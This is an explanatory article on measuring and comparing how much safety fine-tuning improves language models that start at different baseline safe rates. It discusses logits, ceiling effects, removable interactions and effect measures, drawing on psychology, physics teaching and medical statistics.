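# Comparing the Effects of Alignment Fine-Tuning Across Models That Start at Different Baselines

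## What does it mean for fine-tuning to work better on one model than on another?

Alignment fine-tuning is further training meant to change how a language model behaves, for example to make it refuse harmful requests or flatter users less. A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece. It gains most of its abilities in *pretraining*, by learning to predict the next piece across a very large amount of text. After pretraining alone, a model will often answer a harmful request much as it answers a harmless one, so developers train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples and then test whether its behaviour changed.

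The same fine-tuning can raise one model's safety score by twenty points and another's by only two. Whether the training worked better on the first model can depend on what "worked better" means, since the phrase has several meanings.

### The training and its starting point

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, for example, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built a large multilingual collection of harmful and harmless prompts and used it to train several openly available models. The first stage was *supervised fine-tuning*, which gives the model a prompt with a good answer and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that answer more probable. A good answer is a refusal if the prompt is harmful and a helpful reply if it is harmless. Roughly three quarters of the training mix for this stage was general instruction data. The second stage was *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), in which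 the model produces several answers to the same prompt, another model labels them, and the training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one.

The *starting model* is the model as it was before the fine-tuning under study. It may have had only pretraining, or already a good deal of safety training. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the open model OLMo 3 7B after pretraining and again after its developers had finished training it. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the pretrained version gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time and the finished Instruct version 3.9%. Neuwinger and colleagues then used the Instruct version as one of their starting models. A reader who sees only the name "Olmo" will miss that the second comparison started from the model that the first ended with.

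### From responses to a safe rate

A safety test is a list of *items*, each consisting of a test prompt and its scoring rule. The tester runs each prompt through the model and marks the response as safe or unsafe. Somewhat unusually for a test, the "correct" response is often a refusal. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, describes the results as a table with a row for each model, a column for each item and, in the simplest case, a one or a zero in each cell.

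A model's *safe rate* is the share of items on which it gives the response scored as safe, and its *failure rate* is one minus the safe rate. A model with 170 safe responses on 200 items has a safe rate of 85% and a failure rate of 15%. Anthropic reports the safe rate as a "harmless response rate", and many papers report the failure rate as an "attack success rate" or "unsafe rate". These rates don't count refusals of harmless requests, which testers measure separately as *over-refusal*.

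People can mark responses, but tests with thousands of responses usually rely on software. The crudest kind looks for set phrases, and it does badly. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a phrase detector marked under 1% of responses as unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. A *classifier* is a model trained specifically for marking. A *model judge* is a general language model that follows written grading instructions. The judge in *Single Canonical Prompts* agreed well with a human annotator on 185 responses, with a kappa of 0.86 for unsafe answers (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect).

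Many responses are neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe. For example, a model may refuse and then supply half of the information anyway. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes an audit in which two model judges sorted responses into three categories, which the main analysis then merged into safe and unsafe. The judges agreed much more often on borderline responses after the merger, but two categories can't show partial improvement.

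The choice of grader can change the safe rate by several points. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, human annotators marked 314 of 500 responses as safe (62.8%), while a model judge marked 274 of the same responses as safe (54.8%). The judge was stricter in nearly all the disagreements. Disagreement over individual responses does not always change the overall rate so much. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three alternative classifiers agreed with the main one on only 85% to 91% of responses, but the failure rate under study changed by at most 0.65 points. Errors may also depend on the subject matter. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that model judges are better at spotting explicit harm such as violence than bad advice in regulated fields such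 as finance.

A judge's bias does not necessarily cancel out when the same judge marks a model before and after training. Neuwinger and colleagues had two more judges re-mark a sample of their responses, including responses from Apertus-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Under the main judge, the failure rate fell by 8.4 points for Apertus and 13.7 for Llama. With Llama-3.3-70B as judge, the falls were 6.5 and 17.0. Under the classifier Llama Guard 4, the order reversed, with falls of 13.1 points for Apertus and 10.7 for Llama. Both models improved under every judge, and the sample was small enough (about 2,500 responses to harmful prompts, across six model versions and two tests) for chance to explain part of the reversal. Even so, a gap of a few points is weak evidence that fine-tuning worked better on one model than on another.

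### Gains and limits

The *raw gain* is the safe rate after fine-tuning minus the safe rate before, in percentage points. OLMo 3 went from 61.0% to 96.1% safe on SORRY-Bench, a raw gain of 35.1 points. On AILuminate, another set of harmful prompts, Latif and colleagues found that its safe rate rose from 64.6% to 90.2%, a raw gain of 25.6 points. The model and the training were the same both times, so the raw gain depends on the test as well as the model.

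*Headroom* is the distance between a model's starting rate and the limit the rate is moving towards. OLMo 3 started with 39 points of headroom on SORRY-Bench, while a model that starts at 98% has two.

A *ceiling effect* is the compression of differences when scores lie near the highest possible value: the model that starts at 98% cannot gain more than two points, however much the training changed it. A *floor effect* is the same compression near the lowest possible value. If a test contains only prompts so well disguised that every model complies, a mild improvement may leave every safe rate at zero. (The two names swap when a paper reports failure rates, since a safe rate near its ceiling is a failure rate near its floor.)

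Headroom depends on the test items as well as on the model. Neuwinger and colleagues tested the Instruct version of Olmo on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, in English and in translation. After training, its failure rate in English fell from 1.3% to 0.3%, a drop of one point. Its average failure rate over 60 languages fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, a drop of 18.6 points. Someone who tested only in English would have concluded that the training barely helped Olmo.

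A *saturated test* is one on which most of the models compared score near the limit, so it hardly separates them. For example, five recent Claude models all scored between 99.89% and 100% on single harmful requests about child safety, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the document of test results that accompanies the model. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found that 29 of 60 widely used language-model tests were saturated. They distinguish saturation from stagnation, where the leading models are also statistically indistinguishable but their scores are not near the limit.

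### Odds and logits

The headroom problem arises because percentages stop at 0 and 100. Odds and logits express the same information on different scales.

The *odds* of a safe response are the safe rate divided by the failure rate. A safe rate of 80% gives odds of 80/20 = 4, or four safe responses for every unsafe one. The *logit* is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the safe rate as a fraction. For 80% it is ln 4, or about 1.39. The logit is zero at a safe rate of 50% and negative below that, and it has no upper or lower limit.

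Logits are useful here because two models can shift equally in logits but have quite different raw gains. They are also the usual scale of item response models, which estimate a model's underlying tendency separately from item difficulty.

### Three questions that one comparison can raise

The multilingual HarmBench results of Neuwinger and colleagues are a good example. Each starting model below was already instruction-tuned, and each then went through both stages of the safety recipe. The last two columns are calculated from the failure rates.

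| Starting model | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Raw gain (points) | Rise in logit of safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% | 2.9% | 18.6 | 2.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 2.0% | 13.9 | 2.23 |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% | 1.4% | 8.9 | 2.09 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% | 1.3% | 1.0 | 0.58 |

*Which fine-tuned model is safest now?* Apertus-v1.5 is the safest at 1.3%, but this is hardly distinguishable from the older Apertus's 1.4% (95% confidence interval: 1.0% to 1.9%). This comparison does not depend on the starting rates.

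Olmo's failures fell by far the most, with 18.6 fewer unsafe answers per hundred harmful prompts after training than before. However, Olmo is also the least safe of the four models after training.

*Which model responded most strongly to the training?* Raw gain is a poor guide because Apertus-v1.5 could not have gained more than 2.3 points. Measured in logits, Olmo and Llama gained about the same amount and the older Apertus slightly less, so most of the spread in their raw gains disappears. Apertus-v1.5 still gained less than the other three. It may have responded less to the training, but judge error could also have limited its measured gain. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in a hundred would report a failure rate of about 1% even if every answer were safe, and Apertus-v1.5 ended at 1.3%. Logits are also only one possible scale, and another could rank the models differently.

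The four models also did not get quite the same training. The Apertus models trained on the full mix of about 2.3 million examples, while Llama and Olmo trained on a sample of 400,000 from it, using different training software. In the DPO stage, each model learned from its own answers, and a harmful prompt supplied a training pair only if the model had both refused it and complied with it in different attempts. A model that almost never complies therefore gets few training pairs from harmful prompts. Differences in how the models respond to fine-tuning could partly be due to how much training they received.

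Some questions can be answered without knowing which model responded most. A company choosing one of the four for a product wants the safest, and can ignore where each began. Someone estimating how much harm the training prevented on a given model needs the drop in that model's failures. Final failure rates alone can sometimes settle a question about training method. Neuwinger and colleagues applied their data to both pretrained-only and instruction-tuned models to learn at what stage of a model's development to add it. The older Apertus ended at 1.5% in one case and 1.4% in the other, so the stage hardly mattered on this test.

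How strongly a model responds to fine-tuning matters when results from some models are used to predict the effect on others. A developer choosing between training methods usually tries them on existing models, then uses the best one on a new model with a different baseline. A researcher who says that a method carries over to new models is making the same kind of prediction. Neuwinger and colleagues describe the effect on attack success as consistent across model families. All four failure rates fell, but one fell by 18.6 points and another by 1.0 point, so the raw gains were hardly consistent. Measured in logits, the effect was consistent for three of the four models.

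Suppose a fifth model starts with a failure rate of 5%, so the rate cannot fall by 18.6 points. If the recipe lowers every model's log-odds of failure by about 2.2, the new model should end near 0.6%. If the recipe brings every model to roughly the same failure rate, the new model should end between 1.3% and 2.9%, as the other four did. The table gives some support to both forecasts, which differ by a factor of two to five.

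## Why can equal effects produce unequal gains?

The forecast that a fifth model would end near 0.6% assumed that the training shifts every model by the same number of logits. Equal shifts in logits usually produce unequal raw gains. Take three imaginary models that go through the same fine-tuning:

| Model | Safe rate before | Safe rate after | Raw gain (points) | Odds before | Odds after | Rise in logit |
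|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80% | 20 | 1.5 | 4 | 0.98 |
| B | 90% | 96% | 6 | 9 | 24 | 0.98 |
| C | 10% | 22.9% | 12.9 | 0.111 | 0.296 | 0.98 |

In every row, the odds after training are 2.67 times the odds before, which is an increase of 0.98 in natural log-odds. Yet Model A gains more than three times as many points as Model B. Headroom alone does not explain the differences in gains, because Model C has 90 points of headroom and still gains less than Model A, which has 40.

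### The slope of the curve

Suppose that each model has a *latent tendency*, written θ, an unobserved quantity that stands for how strongly the model leans towards safe responses. Testers can only infer it from the model's answers. If all items are equally difficult, the simplest assumption is that θ is the logit of the safe rate p. Solving θ = ln(p/(1−p)) for p gives

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)).

Plotted against θ, the safe rate forms an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Its slope is

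dp/dθ = e^(−θ)/(1 + e^(−θ))² = p(1 − p),

because 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) is p and e^(−θ)/(1 + e^(−θ)) is 1 − p. At a safe rate of 50% the slope is 0.25, its highest value, so a rise of 0.1 in θ adds about 2.5 points. At 99% the slope is about 0.01, and the same rise adds a tenth of a point.

Model A stays near the steep middle of the curve, and its slope falls from 0.24 to 0.16 as it moves. Models B and C both start at a slope of 0.09, but B moves towards the flat top (0.04 at 96%) while C moves towards the middle (0.18 at 22.9%), so C gains twice as much. A shift of 0.98 logits can add at most 24 points, when a model goes from 38% to 62%.

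### What an unknown curve leaves open

The example specified the curve that relates the safe rate to whatever the training changes. For real models, nobody knows this curve exactly. Psychologists have the same problem with memory, and *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) explains the consequences.

Loftus imagined an experiment in which people try to recall something after 5 or 20 seconds, under one of two conditions. Recall falls further in the second condition, so a research report would probably conclude that forgetting is faster there. Loftus objected that recall rates matter only as evidence of something else, such as the quality of the stored information, and that the conclusion depends on how quality translates into recall. Loftus drew four possible curves relating quality to recall. Under two of them, quality still declined faster in the second condition. Under the third,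 it declined equally in both, and under the fourth, it declined faster in the *first*.

Under all four curves, memory is better in the first condition and gets worse with time. These conclusions depend only on the assumption that better information means better recall. Similarly, the safe rates of Models A and B show that training made both models safer and that B was safer than A throughout, but they don't show which model the training changed more.

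Statisticians call this kind of difference an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one factor (here, fine-tuning) depends on another (here, the model). Loftus called an interaction uninterpretable if the unknown curve could have produced or hidden it.

Knowing that all the scores lie on the flattening part of the curve can help show which model moved further in θ. Suppose one model goes from 60% to 70% and another from 80% to 90%. The raw gains are equal, but the second model gained its ten points where the curve is flatter, so it must have moved further in θ. This holds for any curve that flattens throughout this range. Knowing only that the curve is S-shaped doesn't help, according to Loftus, because an S gets steeper in one part and flatter in another. If the less safe model gains more points, as A does compared with B, even a curve known to flatten doesn't show which model moved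 further. The multilingual HarmBench results of Neuwinger and colleagues follow this pattern.

### Which differences another scale can remove

A *removable interaction* is a difference in effects that disappears when the outcome is put on another scale that keeps the same order. Model A's safe rate rises from 60% to 80%, and Model B's from 90% to 96%. If we relabel these four rates as 0, 1, 2 and 3, each model gains exactly 1. The same relabeling would work if A had gone from 60% to 61% and B from 90% to 99%. It only requires that both models move in the same direction and that neither overtakes or catches up with the other.

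Rescaling can also equalize the gains of the four real models, because all of them improved and they stayed in the same order: Olmo, Llama, the older Apertus, Apertus-v1.5. Their eight safe rates run from 78.5% (Olmo before training) to 98.7% (Apertus-v1.5 after it). If these rates are assigned the values 0, 1, 2, 3, 3.5, 4, 5 and 6.5, in order, every model gains 3, including Apertus-v1.5, whose raw gain is one point. This scale is contrived, since the step from 98.6% to 98.7% counts for more than the step from 89.7% to 97.1%. But it preserves the order of the scores, so ruling it out takes some argument about what a sensible scale looks like.

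Some comparisons between models hold on every scale that preserves the order of scores. If one model improves while another gets worse, this is true on all such scales. If the weaker model overtakes the stronger, it also gains more on all of them. For example, suppose one model goes from 60% to 85% and another from 75% to 80%. The second model's interval lies within the first's, so the first model gains more on any such scale.

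Testing two models before and after training gives three effects: the average gain, the average gap between the models, and the interaction, which is half the difference between the two gains. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) shows that the smallest of the three is always uninterpretable. For Olmo and Apertus-v1.5, the average gain is 9.8 points, the average gap is 10.4 and the interaction is 8.8. Because the interaction is the smallest, the scores alone do not establish that Olmo responded more strongly, even though its gain was 17.6 points larger.

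Equal effects can produce unequal gains even when the measurements are perfect. Garcia-Marques and colleagues imagine runners who learn either three months or one week before a 5 km race that they have a free place, and who run either alone or with a friend. Early notice adds two training runs a week and a friend adds one, regardless of the other condition. Runners told late finish in 30 minutes alone and 25 with a friend, while those told early finish in 23 and 22. A friend therefore saves the late group five minutes and the early group only one, although the effect on training is the same, because each added training run shortens the finishing time by less than the one before. Fine-tuning could likewise strengthen some internal disposition equally in two models but change the behaviour of one much more than the other.

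The curve can also make unequal effects look equal. The two models that each gained ten points, one from 60% and the other from 80%, moved by 0.44 and 0.81 logits respectively.

### Ties and ceilings

Suppose one model goes from 60% to 98% and another from 90% to 98%. The first gained more on every order-preserving scale, so Loftus would have counted the interaction as interpretable. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) classifies such cases separately, as "borderline nonremovable". The conclusion depends on the final scores being exactly equal, and a test that finds no significant difference does not establish that they are, especially near a ceiling, where small differences are hard to detect. Without the separate class, a researcher could get a strong conclusion just by including a condition that is too easy or too hard.

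When a fine-tuning recipe seems to bring every model to about the same final rate, it is hard to tell whether rescaling could make their gains equal. The two Apertus models ended at 98.6% and 98.7%. If the older model had finished slightly ahead, it would have overtaken the newer one, and no rescaling could have equalized their gains. The two rates are too close to tell whether it did.

Comparisons are more useful when both groups start at the same level. Wagenmakers and colleagues describe a procedure called matching, used in studies of age and forgetting. Researchers first find how much study time each person needs to recall, say, half of a list. Young and old participants then start level, so any later gap between them has the same direction on every scale. The equivalent for language models would be to compare models that have the same safe rate before fine-tuning, well away from 0% and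 100%.

A hard ceiling distorts comparisons more than a curve does, because it erases differences instead of compressing them. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan (2021) simulated two groups in which a predictor had exactly the same effect, then capped the scores. An ordinary regression estimated a weaker effect in the group nearer the cap, but the difference disappeared when they used a regression that treats a top score as "this much or more". The problem gets worse the further apart the groups start, since that pushes one of them closer to the cap. In an earlier version of the paper, they point out that a scale on which every case has the same value removes all effects, including interactions, and a saturated test comes close to being such a scale.

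### How few psychologists knew

Wagenmakers and colleagues tested whether psychologists had learned the lesson after 33 years. They gave 100 people, mostly master's students, doctoral students and professors, three imaginary experiments, each with a graph and a conclusion about an underlying process. Only four people recognised that one of the interactions was removable. *Accompanying Materials for "On the Interpretation of Uninterpretable Interactions"*, a supplement to the survey, sorts the 268 written explanations by type. About half cited the plotted values and the significant result, and nine mentioned that a change of scale could matter. The sample came from one psychology department and a seminar on formal models, whose audience should have been more likely than most to spot the problem.

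None of the 14 introductory statistics textbooks they checked mentioned removable interactions. In the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*, they found 66 significant two-by-two interactions, of which only four were clearly or apparently non-removable. No article in the volume cited Loftus.

### How often percentage points mislead

Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022), in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, measured how often using the wrong scale makes an interaction appear where none exists. They simulated yes-or-no outcomes that depended on two factors through the S-shaped curve above, with no interaction in logits. They then tested for an interaction with logistic regression, which works in logits, and with a linear model, which works directly in probabilities, like a comparison of raw gains. They repeated this on 10,000 simulated data sets for each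 combination of settings, with 250 to 1,000 observations per data set.

At the usual significance threshold, a sound test should detect an interaction in 5% of cases where none exists, and logistic regression did. When both factors had a coefficient of 1, the linear model's false positive rate exceeded 5% at every sample size once more than 75% of outcomes were "yes". With larger samples, it began to exceed 5% when the share of "yes" outcomes was much closer to 50%. With weaker factors (coefficients of 0.25 and 0.75), small samples were less affected.

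More data made the errors more frequent, because the linear model was estimating a real difference in percentage points with growing precision. Models A and B, whose shifts in logits are equal, show how fast this happens. Suppose a tester runs each model before and after training, treats the responses as independent, and tests whether the raw gains differ. The difference is significant about 27% of the time with 50 items per run, about 78% of the time with 200, and almost always with 1,000.

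The direction of the error is predictable too. Near its midpoint, the S-shaped curve is approximately

p ≈ 1/2 + θ/4 − θ³/48.

Let θ = β₀ + β₁x + β₂z, where x marks whether the model has had the fine-tuning, z measures how safe it was to begin with, and β₀ sets the overall level. Cubing θ produces the term −β₀β₁β₂xz/8, which the linear model fits as an interaction, even though θ has none. As a result, the safer model appears to gain less from fine-tuning when most responses are safe (β₀ > 0) and more when most are unsafe (β₀ < 0). For example, a much harder test might lower every logit by 3. Model A's rate of safe responses would then rise from 6.9% to 16.6% and Model B's from 30.9% to 54.4%, so B would now have the larger gain.

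Published results can depend on whether the analysis is linear or logistic. Domingue and colleagues cite a 2020 study of genetic risk, trauma and depression by Coleman and coauthors. Genetic risk was significantly more strongly associated with depression in people who had experienced trauma when the analysis was linear, but the association was equally strong in both groups when it was logistic.

### Is the logit only another choice?

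One objection is that the linear model's findings were "false" only because the simulations assumed equal effects in logits, and the logit is also a chosen scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues agree that it is a choice, and write that even if effects are equal in logits, patterns on other plausible scales are no less valuable. They doubt that a single proper scale exists, since any psychological quantity may depend nonlinearly on some lower-level quantity.

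Rohrer and Arslan note that psychologists tend to judge interactions on the logit scale, while sociologists and economists generally prefer probabilities. They suggest choosing the scale based on the decision being made, and illustrate this with a simulated company that mentors some employees to stop them from quitting. Mentoring cuts quitting from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff, and from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff. The drop is larger for on-site staff in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but larger for remote staff in logits (1.46 against 0.59). A company that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible now should mentor on-site staff. If it expects the high on-site quitting rate to be temporary, and the effects in logits to stay the same, it should concentrate on remote staff.

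Wagenmakers and colleagues likewise do not object to interactions that researchers interpret at the level of the observed data, such as the number of unsafe answers that training prevented. The problem arises when researchers use a difference in points to make claims about how strongly each model responded.

For claims of that kind, the logit has some advantages over percentage points. It has no limits, and it follows from a simple account of how responses arise, in which a model gives the safe response whenever its tendency plus some random noise exceeds a threshold. Logits correspond to noise that follows a logistic distribution. If the noise is normally distributed instead, the matching scale is the *probit*, on which Models A, B and C gain 0.59, 0.47 and 0.54. The three effects are then no longer quite equal, but A's gain is only a quarter larger than B's, whereas in percentage points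 it was more than three times as large. Rohrer and Arslan observe that logits and probabilities agree closely near 50%, so the choice of scale matters most for models near 0% or 100%.

Item response theory estimates θ from the pattern of answers across items. Its scores depend on an assumed curve, but they offer a better-grounded scale than raw totals. Embretson (1996) argued in *Item Response Theory Models and Spurious Interaction Effects in Factorial ANOVA Designs* that interactions without a crossover are meaningful only on a scale with equal units, which raw totals do not provide. Morse, Johanson and Griffeth (2012) studied questionnaires with several answer categories in *Using the Graded Response Model to Control Spurious Interactions*. They found that raw scores produced too many false interactions under some conditions and that item response scores reduced the problem.

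Wagenmakers and colleagues recommend trying several plausible scales and trusting a pattern more if it appears on all of them. In the multilingual results, the probits of the safe rates rose by 1.11 for Olmo, 1.06 for Llama, 0.93 for the older Apertus and 0.23 for Apertus-v1.5. Olmo and Llama are in the opposite order on the logit scale, but the difference between them is tiny on both scales. Apertus-v1.5 moved at most about a quarter as far as Olmo on either scale. There is a scale on which all four gains are equal, but the logit and probit scales are both far from it.

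## On which scale should a gain be reported?

A paper can report the same result in at least four ways. In the table below, p₀ and p₁ are the safe rates before and after fine-tuning, and f₀ and f₁ are the failure rates. Models A, B and C are the imaginary models whose logits all rose by 0.98.

| Measure | Formula | Model A (60% to 80%) | Model B (90% to 96%) | Model C (10% to 22.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
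| Raw gain | p₁ − p₀ | 20 points | 6 points | 12.9 points |
| Proportional fall in failures | (f₀ − f₁)/f₀ | 50% | 60% | 14% |
| Share of headroom gained | (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀) | 50% | 60% | 14% |
| Odds ratio | [p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₀/(1 − p₀)] | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

Model A has the largest raw gain, Model B has the largest proportional fall in failures, and all three have the same odds ratio. Someone who wanted Model C to come first could report the proportional rise in safe responses, which is 129% for C, 33% for A and 7% for B.

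Each measure can also serve as a forecasting rule. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, call this rule the effect function, which takes a starting rate and an effect size and returns the rate after treatment. Suppose a developer has fine-tuned only Model A and wants to forecast the failure rates of B and C. If the raw gain carries over, C will fall from 90% to 70%, and B from 10% to minus 10%, which is impossible. If the proportional fall carries over, C will end at 45% and B at 5%. If the odds ratio carries over, C will end at 77.1% and B at 4%. The proportional and odds-ratio forecasts differ by only one point for B but by 32 points for C.

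### Raw gain and expected harm

The raw gain is the number of unsafe answers that training prevents per hundred prompts, which makes it the natural measure for estimating harm. If a model receives N harmful requests and each unsafe answer does harm h on average, training reduces the expected harm by

N × h × (f₀ − f₁).

If each model received a million harmful requests, training would reduce unsafe answers by 200,000 for Model A and 60,000 for Model B, even though B's proportional reduction is larger. If B received ten times as many harmful requests as A, it would have the larger reduction, at 600,000.

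Doctors face the same issue when they decide whom to treat. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a blood pressure drug that cuts five-year stroke risk to 0.6 times its previous level in patients at moderate risk (about 20%) and mild risk (1.5%). The proportional reduction is the same in both groups, but doctors must treat 13 moderate-risk patients to prevent one stroke, compared with 167 mild-risk patients. This *number needed to treat* is one divided by the raw difference in risk.

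Risk ratios and odds ratios can also make a tiny change look large. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Is OR "portable" in meta-analysis?*, imagine a risk that rises from one in a million to ten in a million. Both ratios are about 10, while the raw difference is nine in a million. Over a billion relevant requests to a chatbot, though, that difference would mean 9,000 extra failures.

A raw gain on a test equals the reduction in real failures only if the test resembles real use. Suppose nine in ten harmful requests to Olmo are in English, where its failure rate fell by one point, and the rest are spread evenly across the 60 languages of multilingual HarmBench, where the rate fell by 18.6 points on average. Olmo's failure rate in actual use would then fall by about 2.8 points.

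The raw gain is much less useful for forecasting, because it stays constant across models only if training corrects the same number of answers per hundred in each, no matter how many the model got wrong before training.

### Failures removed and headroom gained

For a rising safe rate, the proportional fall in failures and the share of headroom gained are the same number:

(p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀) = [(1 − f₁) − (1 − f₀)]/f₀ = (f₀ − f₁)/f₀.

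The headroom of a safe rate is the failure rate, so closing 60% of the remaining headroom is the same result as reducing failures by 60%.

This measure stays constant if training removes the same share of failures from every model. It suits a developer who has a target failure rate and wants to know what share of the remaining failures a method will remove. It also fits most of Neuwinger and colleagues' multilingual results. Failures fell by 87% for Olmo and Llama and by 86% for the older Apertus, although their raw gains differed widely. Apertus-v1.5 is again the exception, at about 43%.

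The odds ratios for the same three models are also similar, at 9.2, 9.3 and 8.1, so the results can't show which of the two measures is more stable. For the imaginary fifth model that starts with 5% failures, the choice hardly matters, because the forecast is 0.7% with a constant proportional fall and 0.6% with a constant odds ratio. For a model that starts at 60%, the forecasts are about 8% and 14% respectively, but none of the four models started above 22%.

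The two measures come apart in a predictable way. If training multiplies every model's odds of a safe response by k, the proportional fall in failures is

1 − 1/[1 + (k − 1)p₀].

The share of unsafe responses that fine-tuning removes grows with the starting safe rate p₀. With an odds ratio of k = 2.67, it is close to zero for a model that is almost never safe and approaches 62.5% for a model that is almost always safe. It levels off near the ceiling, so the two forecasts agree there.

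The proportional fall in failures is also unstable near the ceiling, because it depends on very few responses. A model that goes from two failures to one on a 200-item test has halved its failures, but one more unsafe answer would erase the improvement. If the model starts with no failures, the measure is undefined.

### Normalised gain in physics teaching

Physics teachers have used the headroom measure for decades under the name *normalised gain*. *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods* (Hake, 1998) collected results from 62 introductory courses, in which 6,542 students took a multiple-choice mechanics test before and after the course. Average pretest scores ranged from 18% to 71%. Courses with higher pretest scores tended to have smaller raw gains (a correlation of −0.49), but normalised gain was almost unrelated to pretest scores (+0.02). Hake concluded that normalised gain allowed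 a fair comparison between very different groups of students. Traditional lecture courses gained 23% of their headroom on average, and courses built around discussion and hands-on work gained 48%.

Later studies did find a relationship between normalised gain and pretest scores. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, examined 4,551 students in 89 science and mathematics courses and found a correlation of 0.43. They also calculated Cohen's *d*, which divides the raw gain by the spread of the students' scores, and found no reliable correlation with pretest scores. The choice of measure affected conclusions about fairness between men and women. Men had started with higher scores in almost all of the 43 courses where the two groups were compared. By normalised gain, men improved more than women in 33 of these courses, but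 by Cohen's *d*, in only 22. Nissen and colleagues concluded that normalised gain is biased in favour of groups with high pretest scores.

The formula above predicts this pattern if every group's logit shifts by the same amount. Model B corresponds to the class with the high pretest score. It gains the largest share of its headroom, although its logit rose no more than the others'.

However, students who already know more physics may learn more from a course, so a correlation between normalized gain and pretest scores doesn't by itself show a fault in the formula. Nissen and colleagues' conclusion also depends on treating Cohen's *d* as the better measure. Coletta and Steinert (2020), in *Why normalized gain should continue to be used*, defended normalized gain and proposed that researchers also consider students' scores on reasoning or admissions tests. *Another reason why normalized gain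 should continue to be used* (2024) attributes the correlation to measurement error in the test scores. McKagan, Sayre and Madsen (2016), in *Normalized gain*, an online guide for teachers, mention a later analysis of published results that found no correlation.

Christman, Miller and Stewart (2024), in *Beyond normalized gain*, compared semesters of one course at one university, using matched scores from 4,409 students. Spring students arrived better prepared than autumn students, and both normalised gain and Cohen's *d* were higher in spring, so neither measure had removed the influence of the starting point.

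### When the rate falls

Normalised gain works badly when a score falls. For a rate that moves from r to r′, it is (r′ − r)/(1 − r). A rise can't give a result above 1, because r′ can't exceed 1. A fall to zero gives −r/(1 − r), which is −1 from a start of 50%, −9 from 90% and −99 from 99%, and decreases without limit as the start approaches 100%.

A few losses can therefore dominate an average. Suppose nine models each go from 80% to 90% safe, which scores 0.5, and a tenth goes from 98% to 88%, which scores −5. The average is −0.05, a slight loss, even though nine of the ten models halved their failures. Nissen and colleagues note that an individual student's gain score on their tests could go as low as about −32.

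Which direction of change has no limit also depends on the outcome the researcher counts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a benchmark by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), applies the formula to the rate of *misaligned* behaviour, so its scores have no limit in the direction of improvement.

One fix is to divide gains by the room above the starting score and losses by the room below it. The result always lies between −1 and +1. Marx and Cummings proposed this for physics tests in 2007 under the name *normalised change*. Medical statisticians derived the same formula in a different way, and Huitfeldt and colleagues discuss it as the *switch relative risk*. Counting unsafe answers instead of safe ones changes only the sign. But the measure still doesn't treat a gain and its reversal equally. Going from 80% to 90% scores 0.5, while going back scores −0.11.

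### Odds ratios

A gain and its reversal cancel when they are reported as odds ratios. Going from 80% to 90% multiplies the odds of a safe response by 2.25, and going back divides them by 2.25. Applying the same odds ratio to every model shifts their log-odds equally, and the predicted rates always lie between 0% and 100%. This makes odds ratios convenient for comparing models that have very different baselines.

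Odds ratios can be very large when rates are near 0% or 100%. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a rate that rises from 96% to 99.5%, a difference of 3.5 points and an odds ratio of 8.29. If a model ends with no failures, the odds ratio is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count, but the result then depends on the number of test items. A model that goes from 99% to 100% safe has an adjusted odds ratio of about 5 on a test with 200 items and about 21 on a test with 1,000.

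Readers also tend to mistake odds for probabilities. If a risk doubles from 40% to 80%, the odds ratio is 6. Xiao and colleagues worry that journalists and doctors will take this to mean that the risk rose sixfold.

The odds ratio is *non-collapsible*, which means that its value for a whole test need not be an average of its values for the parts. Suppose half of a test's items are easy and half are hard, and training raises a model's safe rate from 60% to 80% on the easy half and from 20% to 40% on the hard half. The odds ratio is 2.67 on each half but only 2.25 on the whole test, where the safe rate rises from 40% to 60%. The raw gain is 20 points on each half and 20 points overall.

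So two models can have the same odds ratio on every item and still have different odds ratios on the whole test. The gap between 2.67 and 2.25 comes from pooling items of unequal difficulty, not from noise or the training.

### Which measure carries over?

Medical researchers have argued for decades about which measure of a treatment's effect carries over best from one group to another, because the patients in a trial often face different risks from the patients a doctor sees. The main candidates are the odds ratio and the *risk ratio*, which is the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it. For unsafe answers, the risk ratio is f₁/f₀, which equals one minus the proportional fall in failures.

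In *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020) argued that researchers should stop using the risk ratio. They showed mathematically that if the odds ratio stays fixed while an outcome becomes more common, the risk ratio moves towards 1. They also examined 140,620 trials from the Cochrane database, a large collection of medical reviews, and found no association between the odds ratio and how common the outcome was.

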